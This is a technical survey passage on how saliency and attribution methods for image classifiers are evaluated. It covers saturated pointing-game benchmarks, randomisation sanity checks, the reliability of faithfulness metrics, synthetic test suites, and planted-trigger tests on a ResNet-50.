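Simpler criteria don't require choosing a noise model. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and counted a benchmark as saturated if the normalised gap between the best and the median model was below 0.05. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period approaches zero. Both criteria, however, treat a gap of 0.04 the same on 100 images as on 10,000.

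Many benchmark papers don't estimate the noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What a cluster at the ceiling can mean

When several methods score close to the ceiling, there are at least four possible explanations:

- **The task is solved.** The methods do what the test measures, and there is little left to improve.
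- **The test is too easy.** Even poor maps would score well.
- **The test ignores the differences between the maps.** Some maps are better than others, but not in a way that affects the score.
- **The methods share a bias.** They all favour something that usually coincides with the right answer, such as the centre of the image.

Nishankar and colleagues ran the pointing game on ResNet-50 with 11 methods. Eight scored at least 0.92, and the top five scored 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.95. The researchers call the test "effectively saturated", although the default index would be only moderate, at 0.65.

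A baseline that ignores the model shows how easy the test is. Here, a random point landed in the object's box 61% of the time, because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. A method with a mild preference for the centre would score even higher. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution methods for video, includes a control map that always marks the centre of the frame and still got substantial localisation scores. If the baselines had scored close to zero, a cluster of methods near the ceiling would be much better evidence that those methods had solved the task.

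A second measure can show whether the maps differ in ways the first one doesn't detect. Nishankar and colleagues rescored some of the methods with the energy-based pointing game, using the object's exact outline as the mask. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and VarGrad (the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image) both scored 0.58 and SmoothGrad scored 0.46, although all three had scored 0.97 or 0.98 in the original pointing game. On three other classifiers, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the original game but only 0.51 to 0.60 in the energy-based version.

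The new measure replaced the box with an outline and the highest point with a share of the attribution mass, and either change could have lowered Grad-CAM's score. On two of the three classifiers, Grad-CAM's maps also came from a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide, which is too coarse to follow an outline. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that about half of Grad-CAM's attribution was wrong. But the comparison shows that the pointing game measured only part of what distinguishes these maps. In *READ*, too, one method led on pointing while another led on the share of mass inside the boxes.

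A shared bias is harder to detect, because the methods agree with each other. The images they miss can provide a clue. If two methods each miss 10% of the objects for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same object about 1% of the time. If they miss the same 10%, the misses have a common cause. That cause could be a bias, wrong boxes or objects that the classifier didn't recognise, so someone has to look at the images. If most of the shared misses were dark objects, that would suggest the known weakness of input×gradient and of integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The best check is a test set in which the bias leads to the wrong answer, such as one with dark objects near the edge of the frame.

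The evidence that a task is solved is strongest when the baselines score low, other measures agree, and the remaining misses turn out to be annotator or classifier errors. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news in that case. The gradient-based methods' near-perfect scores on DiFull, the grid test with disconnected cells, are a modest example, because these methods have solved the narrow task of giving no credit to pixels that cannot affect the output. The evidence from ResNet-50 looks different, because the pointing game there was too easy and ignored differences between the maps. The methods may also share a bias.

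### What a saturated test is still good for

A test that almost every method passes is a good way to find broken ones. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50, but only 0.70 and 0.55 on two sizes of EfficientViT, a transformer with a cheaper form of attention. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position separately, scored 0.44 on the smaller of the two, well below the 0.61 for a random point. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT's final features vary much less across the image than those of another transformer, which may be why the maps peak in the wrong places. Grad-CAM also failed on the larger EfficientViT by the outline-based measure, with 27% of its mass on the object, compared with 18% for a random map. But a low score doesn't always mean a method is broken, and one LRP variant had a low pointing score on VGG-16 mainly because its maps were grainy.

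The same test can reveal regressions, such as a bug introduced while rewriting a method's code. Small drops are easier to detect near the ceiling, because an average of hits and misses is less noisy there. On 1,000 images, a fall from 0.98 to 0.96 is 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.58 is only 0.9.

A saturated benchmark can also still distinguish weak methods. On ResNet-50, the gradient scored 0.82 and input×gradient 0.86, a gap of 2.4 standard errors, and both were far behind SmoothGrad at 0.97. Zhu and colleagues use saturated language-model benchmarks in a similar way, demoting them to "basic sanity checks".

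### What a saturated test no longer measures

As scores approach the ceiling, small gains are the first to become hard to detect. A method that scores 0.98 on 1,000 images misses 20 of them. A new version that halves the misses scores 0.99, an improvement of only 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant at the 95% level. Improving the maps for the other 980 images doesn't change the score at all. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* describes this as a measure becoming insensitive to the quantity it is supposed to measure. The ceiling also changes the spread and shape of the score distribution, which can make some statistical methods unreliable.

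Correlations with other measures become hard to interpret too. Suppose that, across a wide range of attribution methods, pointing scores have a correlation of r = 0.8 with some measure of faithfulness. Now keep only the best methods, whose pointing scores have a standard deviation u times as large as before. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

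With u = 0.25, it falls to 0.32. The two measures are related in the same way as before, but the remaining pointing scores are too similar to show it. Desai and colleagues excluded four saturated benchmarks before calculating correlations because they differentiated too little between the models.

Restricting the set of entries can also make a correlation appear. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between two language-model benchmarks, MATH and MuSR, in a subset of 188 models, but the correlation disappeared when all the models were included. A negative correlation between pointing and faithfulness among the top few methods would therefore be weak evidence about attribution methods in general.

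Finally, the order of the best methods becomes unreliable. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from tables containing text, proves that how closely two independent benchmarks' rankings agree depends on the gaps between the models relative to the noise. For large benchmarks, the pair of models that is hardest to distinguish limits this agreement.

In the invented pointing game, suppose the two best methods have true scores of 0.92 and 0.915. A test set of 4,952 images would rank them correctly about 82% of the time, if their errors are independent. Two such test sets would agree on the order only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the methods were equally good. Five equally good methods have 120 possible orders, so two test sets would produce the same order less than 1% of the time.

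## Does a high score show that a map is faithful to the model?

A high score is evidence of faithfulness only if an unfaithful map would probably have scored lower. One way to check this is to damage the model, keep the image the same, and see whether the map changes. If the map doesn't change, it can't contain much information about what the model learned.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, damaged networks in two ways. In their weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either layer by layer from output to input, or in one layer at a time with the rest left intact. In their label test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of them right. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones.

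They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly in both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, hardly changed in the weight test, even when every layer had random weights.

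Input×gradient and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of Inception v3, and the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers.

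This happens because both methods multiply by the pixel value. Suppose half of an image's pixels are zero and the rest are equally bright, and two networks have unrelated gradients. Input×gradient is zero at every dark pixel for both networks, so both maps rank the same half of the pixels lowest by absolute score. The rank correlation between the maps is then 0.86 for absolute scores, but 0 for signed scores.

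In a pointing test on a white digit with a black background, if at least one digit pixel has a positive input×gradient score, the highest score falls on the digit whatever the network's weights are. The method would therefore get a perfect pointing score even on an untrained network.

### Were the images too simple?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task distorts the weight test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network should use the digit, and an untrained one has little else to respond to, so the correct maps for the two networks may look alike. In that case, a method that returns similar maps is not at fault. ImageNet could have a similar problem because many of its pictures show one centred object.

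They therefore designed tasks in which the two correct maps have to differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. The gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Another task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. For a trained network, the maps from both methods had positive scores only on the relevant photograph, whereas the maps for an untrained network covered both photographs.

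The reply covers only two attribution methods and the weight test, and it relies on example maps judged by eye. It also can't fully explain the original result. The plain gradient maps changed on the same ImageNet pictures, so the simplicity of the pictures can't be the only reason the guided backpropagation maps didn't.

Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a method which ignores the model is useless for debugging it. But their results show that failing the weight test on one task doesn't prove that a method ignores the model on every task. Passing the test proves even less. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random map would pass easily, because any change in the weights would give a completely different map.

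Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps and reports that these maps change a lot when the model's weights are randomized. This result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. It doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

### Do the metrics give consistent results?

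A metric that measures faithfulness has to be reliable, which means that it gives consistent results. It also has to be valid, which means that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Checking validity requires the true attribution, but anyone can check reliability. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, did so with three concepts from psychological testing:

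- **Inter-rater reliability** is normally the agreement between people who score the same tests. Here, each image acts as a rater, and the question is whether a metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order on every image.
- **Inter-method reliability** is the correlation between two attribution methods' scores across images, under the same metric.
- **Internal consistency** is the correlation between two metrics' scores for the same maps.

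They measured inter-rater reliability with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and an α of 0 means the rankings are random. With many images and no ties, α nearly equals the average rank correlation between the rankings from two images.

Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods and a baseline edge filter on one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using all 10,000 test images. They removed pixels in both orders. They also tested a score we call single-pixel faithfulness, which is the correlation across pixels between the attribution score and the drop in output when only that pixel is changed. The table gives α with and without the edge filter in the ranking.

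| Metric | Mean colour as fill, with / without edge filter | Random colours as fill, with / without edge filter |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 / 0.37 | 0.22 / 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Single-pixel faithfulness | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.09 |

Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and no value in the study was higher than 0.48. Knowing which method is best on average therefore doesn't help much in identifying the best map for a particular image.

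The averages themselves can still be reliable. If the average rank correlation between two images is α, the expected correlation between the average scores from two separate sets of n images is roughly

R = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

Even with α = 0.04, R is 0.98 for sets of 1,000 images. Averaging removes the random differences between images, but not a bias that favours the same methods on every image. A large test set can therefore rank methods very consistently by a property other than faithfulness.

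Inter-method reliability ranged from 0.13 to 0.67. A high value may mean that the score depends more on the image than on the map, so it is not clearly a good result.

Internal consistency was also low. Single-pixel faithfulness correlated at most 0.34 with the most-relevant-first score. Scores from the two removal orders had positive correlations, between 0.11 and 0.77, but a large drop in output is good in one order and bad in the other, so a map that scored well in one tended to score badly in the other. This may be because some images are easier to disrupt than others.

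The ranking of the methods also reversed. Input×gradient and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images, did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge filter and a method with similar-looking maps did best, and input×gradient came last. Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. First, edge-like maps rank large areas of uniform colour as least relevant, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Second, input×gradient and DeepSHAP produce negative scores, so the least-relevant-first order starts with the most negative pixels. Removing these pixels seems to have lowered the network's output on images it classified with very high confidence. The two methods beat a random order only on the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less.

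*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to 14 attribution methods, eight datasets and many more metrics. Most metrics again had a low α, and correlations between metrics were mostly low. The metrics were most consistent on the simplest images, those in MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and no metric was the most reliable on every dataset.

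Which method did better also depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP, which takes much longer to compute than DeepLIFT, gave the better map for 60% to 80% of the ImageNet images by most metrics. On MNIST, though, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every metric.

Gevaert and colleagues recommend a small pilot study to find metrics with a high α that don't duplicate each other. Choosing metrics this way reduces the number of images needed, but it doesn't favor valid metrics. A metric that ranked methods only by how coarse their maps are would probably have an α close to 1.

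### Do rankings hold for other networks and datasets?

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight attribution methods in 26 settings. Each setting combined one of six convolutional networks, one of four datasets and one of the two removal orders. They called a rank correlation strong if it was above 0.8. That threshold is reasonable because, with eight methods, a correlation below about 0.74 would not be statistically significant.

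| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

The rankings were much more stable during training. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite and aerial images, they were almost the same after 100 and 150 passes through the data as after 200. If the rankings were mostly noise, they would have changed here too, so the differences between networks and datasets are probably real. A ranking measured on one checkpoint should also hold for later checkpoints from the same run.

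ROAD, the test that hides which pixels are missing, didn't solve the problem. Duan and colleagues tested it in four settings with two networks, two datasets and both removal orders, and found no strong correlation. This doesn't contradict the original ROAD results, where the two orders had a correlation of about 0.6.

To get one overall ranking, Duan and colleagues built Meta-Rank, which counts how often each method beats each other method across the settings. If method A beats method B with probability P, the difference between their Meta-Rank scores should be

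κ_A − κ_B = log(P / (1 − P))

Input×gradient came first with 2.32 and integrated gradients second with 2.07. A difference of 0.25 corresponds to a P of 56%, or about 15 wins in 26 settings, so the lead is small. An overall ranking is also of limited use to someone with one particular network, which may be an exception.

### Checking the metrics against a known answer

Checking a metric's validity requires a network whose true attribution is known, and designing the images is not enough to ensure that. In *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network on two images, one per class, each with an object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both correctly, but it had learned to use only the objects near the edge. Shown only the central objects, it got 50% right, which is chance. Two training images are an extreme case, but a mask that covered both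 objects would have been wrong for this network.

They therefore set the weights by hand, as the *WOMBAT* benchmark does for molecules. Their main network counts the pixels of each target colour, weighting every pixel equally, and outputs the most common one. They also built a version that imitates how trained networks react to unfamiliar images, where any colour outside the designed set activates extra channels that add unpredictable amounts to the counts.

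The researchers ranked the attribution methods by how well their maps matched the true attribution, then compared this ranking with those from three common metrics, insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n. Like faithfulness correlation, Sensitivity-n compares the drop in output from removing random sets of pixels with each set's total attribution score. The table gives the rank correlations between the metrics' rankings and the true ranking.

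| Metric | Unfamiliar colours disturb the network | Unfamiliar colours have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The ranking from insertion was thus unrelated to the true one when unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, probably because insertion starts with an image that is all fill. Picard and colleagues found the same weakness on a real network. AttributionLab's designers chose how strong the disturbance was, so 0.02 is not an estimate for ordinary classifiers.

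Insertion and deletion fell well short of a perfect correlation even without the disturbance. This may partly be because they ignore the size of the attribution scores, whereas the true ranking uses an F1-score, which doesn't. With aᵢ as the map's score for pixel i and gᵢ as the true attribution, the F1-score is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

precision = Σᵢ |aᵢgᵢ| / Σᵢ |aᵢ|, recall = Σᵢ |aᵢgᵢ| / Σᵢ |gᵢ|

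Suppose four pixels each have a true attribution of 1 and all the others have 0. A map that gives the four pixels 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the others 0, has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.325. Its F1-score is 0.49, just below Zhang and colleagues' pass mark of 0.5. A map that gives all four pixels 1 and the others 0 would have an F1-score of 1. The two maps would get the same insertion and deletion scores, because both maps rank the four relevant pixels first and those pixels contribute equally.

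A method's settings can also change the result. In this setup, integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the images' true background colour, a grey that is almost black. A low score may therefore come from using the wrong baseline with a sound method.

### Localisation, removal tests and confidence

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared four metrics on nine attribution methods and 12 convolutional networks. Several of the networks were "robust", meaning they were trained on images with small changes designed to cause errors. Two of the metrics measure localisation: the pointing game, and a test that compares a box drawn around the strongest part of the map with the annotated box. Across individual maps, these two metrics had a rank correlation of 0.82 with each other, but their correlations with the other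 two, insertion and deletion, were only between −0.10 and 0.18.

Both localisation metrics compare the map with the same annotated box, so their agreement is not evidence that either measures faithfulness. Insertion and deletion scores had a correlation of 0.86, but lower deletion scores are better, so maps that did well on one metric tended to do badly on the other.

The main reason is the network's confidence. Across networks, average confidence correlated with the average deletion score at 0.88. Average confidence was 0.89 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for a robust one. If removing pixels lowers both outputs by the same percentages, the area under the deletion curve is 37% smaller for the robust network. Its maps would then score much better on deletion and much worse on insertion, even if they were equally good. Dividing the curve by the original output, as some versions of the test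 do, would remove this difference.

Confidence is mainly a problem for comparing networks. Two methods that explain the same output of the same network start from the same confidence, so it can't account for a difference between their scores. When Nourelahi and colleagues averaged over ten networks, Grad-CAM and RISE ranked in the top three of eight methods on all four metrics. The best methods overall were therefore fairly consistent across metrics, although the metrics gave conflicting results for individual maps.

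### Transformers and larger models

In 2022, Nourelahi and colleagues recommended Grad-CAM for any convolutional network. Newer results show that this advice doesn't extend to vision transformers. Nishankar and colleagues, who found the pointing game saturated on ResNet-50 in their 2026 benchmark, conclude that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably transfer to transformers. Grad-CAM relies on a simple relationship between the last feature maps and the class score, which in ResNet-50 is an average followed by a linear layer. The original vision transformer uses attention to gather evidence from all patches into a separate "class token", which breaks that relationship.

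ResNet-50 was the only convolutional network among the eight classifiers, so the benchmark can't show how much of the difference is due to the transformer architecture. Poor transfer may be normal between any two designs, since Duan and colleagues rarely found strong agreement even between two convolutional networks.

The benchmark also shows why one good score is not enough. Attention rollout, a method for transformers, gave very stable maps when the image changed slightly, but it localised objects poorly. It combines the attention matrices A_L of successive layers:

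R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents the connections that skip the attention step. The formula doesn't involve the class, so the method returns the same map for every class in an image. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger models have better maps. They used 11 models with 7 million to 303 million parameters, five attribution methods, and three datasets with masks, two of chest X-rays and one of cats and dogs. They evaluated the maps by relevance rank accuracy and by whether positive scores fell inside the mask and negative scores outside it. In most comparisons, the larger models did not score significantly better, and smaller ones often matched or beat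 them.

Training the models on a large general dataset first (pretraining) usually improved their predictions and made their maps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently improve localisation. A map can therefore do better on a randomisation test without matching the annotated region any more closely.

Some models predicted well even though almost none of their attribution fell inside the mask. The models may have relied on cues outside it, or the maps may have been wrong. Small masks also make low scores more likely. In one of the X-ray datasets, the masks cover 1.4% of the image on average, so ranking pixels at random would give a relevance rank accuracy of only about 0.014.

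### Do better scores help people?

People usually use saliency maps for a task, such as spotting wrong predictions. Nourelahi and colleagues regard the resulting improvement in people's speed or accuracy as one of the most objective measures of a map. They didn't measure it, because a user study of about 100 combinations of network and method would have been too expensive. Gevaert and colleagues say it's unclear whether user study results from one dataset apply to another.

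None of the metrics above directly measures this benefit, and a map can be faithful without providing it. A map can rank 50,000 pixels correctly and still be too scattered for anyone to interpret. An unfaithful map can also look convincing. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake the integrated gradients maps of a network trained on shuffled labels for real explanations, because the digit is still clearly visible in them.

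## Do harder tests separate the methods again?

When several attribution methods tie near the ceiling of an easy test, a harder test may show differences between them. Researchers have built such tests by planting evidence in the images, so they know which pixels help a classifier. The networks in these tests learn the task, unlike WOMBAT's hand-set networks, so researchers can only infer which pixels the networks use. The harder tests mostly lower the scores, but only some also widen the gaps between methods, and the ranking can differ from the ranking on photographs.

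### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from Tetris, in grey images of 64 × 64 pixels. A classifier has to sort the images into two classes, and there are four tasks:

- In the linear task, the image contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to background noise.
- In the multiplicative task, the shapes and positions are the same, but the shape weakens the noise beneath it.
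- In the rigid-motion task, a smaller T or L appears at a random position, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each of them either added to the noise or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two signs match, so neither shape is informative without the other.

Each task comes with three backgrounds. The first is independent noise at every pixel. The second is the same noise after a strong blur, which makes neighbouring pixels almost equal. The third is greyscale ImageNet photographs.

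The mask contains the shape's pixels. When the positions are fixed, it contains both positions, because an empty top-left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right.

Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a small convolutional network, and made the shapes strong enough for the models to reach at least 80% accuracy. They then scored 16 attribution methods and four model-ignorant baselines: a random map, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace edge filters.

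### Scoring a map by distance

One of their scores is precision at k, where k is the number of pixels in the mask, as in relevance rank accuracy. Another is the share of the map's mass inside the mask, as in the energy-based pointing game. Neither score depends on how far the wrong pixels are from the shape.

The earth mover's distance does. It treats the map as a pile of earth and the mask as a hole of the same volume, and measures the least work that fills the hole. Let sᵢ be the map's absolute scores and mⱼ the mask, both rescaled to sum to 1, and let dᵢⱼ be the distance between pixels i and j. A transport plan T moves an amount Tᵢⱼ from i to j, and the cost of the best plan is

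OT(s, m) = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼdᵢⱼ, where Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = sᵢ and Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = mⱼ

Clark and colleagues turn this into a score by dividing by the largest distance in the image, δ_max, and subtracting from 1:

score = 1 − OT(s, m) / δ_max

The scale is rather compressed, so a score of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. In a 64 × 64 image, δ_max is 89 pixels. If the mask is a single pixel in the centre, a uniform map's mass has to move about 24.5 pixels on average, which gives a score of about 0.7.

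The three scores also differ on incomplete maps. Suppose a map in the rigid-motion task has all its mass on the central block of a T, one of the shape's four blocks. Its share of mass inside the mask is 1, and its earth mover's score is at least 0.97 because the missing blocks are 4 pixels away. But its precision is about 0.26, even though every marked pixel belongs to the shape.

### How correlated noise creates suppressor variables

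A suppressor variable is a feature that has no information about the class by itself but still helps a model, for example by cancelling noise in another feature. The background of a photograph can do this if it shows how bright the scene is, because a classifier can use that information to correct the object's brightness.

The blurred noise in XAI-TRIS has the same effect. A pixel just outside the T has almost the same noise as a pixel just inside it, so a network can remove most of the noise and keep the shape by subtracting one from the other. This doesn't work with independent noise, because the outer pixel is unrelated to the noise at the inner one.

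The accuracies suggest that the models learn this trick. In the linear task, the linear model reached 90% accuracy with independent noise when the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the mixture. With correlated noise, it reached 100% even though the shape's weight was only 0.02.

Correlated noise lowered the attribution scores in most settings. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors, which the methods highlight along with the shape. The effect was clearest in the rigid-motion task, where a smaller share of the attribution mass fell on the shape.

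The edge filters did surprisingly well. With correlated noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of the attribution methods on the rigid-motion and XOR tasks. On the rigid-motion task, it came first against maps of the fully connected network and almost first against maps of the convolutional one. A blurred background has hardly any edges, so the filter responds mainly to the outline of the shape. The blur therefore makes the test easier for the filter, while making it harder for attribution methods. The networks also needed strong shapes to learn the rigid-motion task, which helps the filter further. Clark and colleagues advise taking the results on that task "with a pinch of salt".

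XAI-TRIS did little to separate the attribution methods. Their scores were fairly similar within most combinations of task, background and network. For example, three methods based on Shapley values were nearly indistinguishable in most cases. No method was best in every combination.

### A method designed to ignore suppressors

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduced PatternLocal, which is meant to remove suppressors from a map. It starts with a linear approximation of the model near the image, such as the one LIME fits. It then measures how strongly each feature varies together with the approximation's output across similar training images, and replaces the approximation's weights with the results.

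Their own example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class depends only on the sign of s₁s₂, so d is noise and x₃ is a suppressor. An ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At a point where s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, its gradient is (1, 3, 2), so the suppressor gets a higher score than x₁. The linear approximation is, up to a constant,

x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ = s₁ + 3s₂

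The noise d has cancelled out, so the approximation's output does not vary with x₃. PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero, while the other two keep their ratio of 1 to 3.

This cancellation requires a wide neighbourhood of training images. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the images scatter roughly equally in every direction, so x₃ no longer varies together with x₁ and x₂. PatternLocal then returns roughly the original weights, including the weight on the suppressor.

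On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the XOR and rigid-motion tasks. In an experiment with 8 × 8 images, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise, and PatternLocal was the only method whose scores stayed stable. But in the rigid-motion task with correlated noise, PatternLocal did about as well as the edge filters, or worse.

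They also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, where a convolutional network had to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones. The table gives the normalised transport cost (lower is better) and the share of mass on the lesions. The last two columns include only features with a score above 0.9.

| Method | Cost, all features | Mass on lesions, all features | Cost, top features | Mass on lesions, top features |
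|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3% | 0.102 | 17% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 3% | 0.196 | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 11% | 0.166 | 46% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 7% | 0.171 | 20% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4% | 0.185 | 0% |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 5% | 0.276 | 0% |

PatternLocal leads in only one of the four columns. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that the top features are the realistic comparison, because people look mainly at the brightest parts of a map. Even on the top features, integrated gradients put a much larger share of its mass on the lesions than PatternLocal did, though this varied enormously between scans. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks is too strong.

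The tuning may also have helped PatternLocal. For each method with adjustable settings, an optimiser tried 200 combinations and kept the one whose maps were closest to the true masks on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four such settings, while the gradient, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation had none. A user with an ordinary network could not tune the settings this way, because they would have no true masks.

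### One region or several

The right answer on a photograph with one object is usually a single region, but a network may base its prediction on several. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested whether attribution methods can handle such cases. Their images show white objects at random places on a black background: a letter A or B, a 10 × 10 box and a 4 × 4 box. Any of these can be missing, which gives 12 kinds of image.

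The labels determine what a network has to learn. Two networks needed one region each, either the large box or the letter. Five had to combine regions. One answered yes only if both boxes were present. The other four followed conditional rules, such as "if there is a small box, report whether the large box is present; otherwise, read the letter." Kim and colleagues checked the rules with images that differed in only one object, and the networks got nearly all new images right.

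In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues tested ten methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP. One score was intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the top-ranked set and the mask divided by the number in either. The two sets are the same size, so a map with precision p scores p / (2 − p), and needs at least two thirds of its top pixels in the mask to reach the pass mark of 0.5. They also measured the share of each map's mass on the relevant objects, again with a pass mark of 0.5, and the share on irrelevant ones.

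For the single-region networks, most methods passed on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. All methods got worse when irrelevant objects appeared in the image, even though the network's rule had not changed.

Every method's average share of mass on the relevant objects fell for the networks that combined regions. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached the pass mark, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. No method passed when scored by intersection over union. The mass had often moved to the wrong objects. The integrated gradients maps highlighted nearly every object in the image whatever the network's rule was, so a user could not have worked out the rule from them. In a talk about the paper, Kim and colleagues showed the audience maps from four networks, two of which relied only on the letter, and asked whether any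 of them did.

The test separates the methods, but the black background may explain part of the gap. If black is stored as zero, methods that multiply by the pixel value put all their mass on the objects, as they do with white digits on black. Most of the better methods multiply in this way, and none of the four weak ones does. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with photographs of baseball stadiums as the background. In the worst cases, all methods then fell far short of the pass mark, even for single-region networks.

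Some of the conditional rules also raise a problem with the mask. A network may answer no because the small box is missing, but a missing object has no pixels to highlight. In XAI-TRIS, the mask can include the empty place because the positions are fixed. In this test the positions are random, so the test counts only the large box as correct, since its presence makes the small box's absence matter. Under one such rule, every method clearly failed on images with only the large box. That failure may be due as much to the limits of what a saliency map can express as to the methods.

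### Planted triggers

A trigger is a pattern that makes a network give an image a particular wrong label. Researchers plant it by adding the pattern to some training images and changing their labels. In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A smiley face pasted anywhere on a photograph then usually made the network label the photograph "bullfrog".

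The comparison of attribution methods used four such triggers, each a 64 × 64 patch on a 224 × 224 image. These patches fooled the network on at least 85% of the images, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than two points. This setting is more realistic than the shapes on noise because it uses a standard network, real photographs and a fault that a user might want to find.

Casper and colleagues scored 16 methods on 100 images by the average absolute difference between each saliency map and the trigger's mask. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but most almost always lost to a blank map, which is zero everywhere. Only occlusion frequently beat the blank map.

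This sounds damning, but the measure explains much of it. For a map with scores aᵢ between 0 and 1 and a mask M, the total difference is

Σ_{i in M} (1 − aᵢ) + Σ_{i outside M} aᵢ

For a blank map, this equals the number of pixels in M. A map therefore scores better than the blank one exactly when more than half of its mass lies on the trigger, the same threshold that Kim and colleagues used. Because the trigger covers 8% of the image, the map must be more than 11 times as bright there, on average, as elsewhere. A map that is ten times as bright on the smiley face as elsewhere would score worse than a blank one, even though a viewer would easily see the face.

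Casper and colleagues similarly point out that a map can be informative without marking the whole trigger and nothing else. But they add that a blank map is still a weak baseline, because a map that marked only one pixel of the trigger would beat it.

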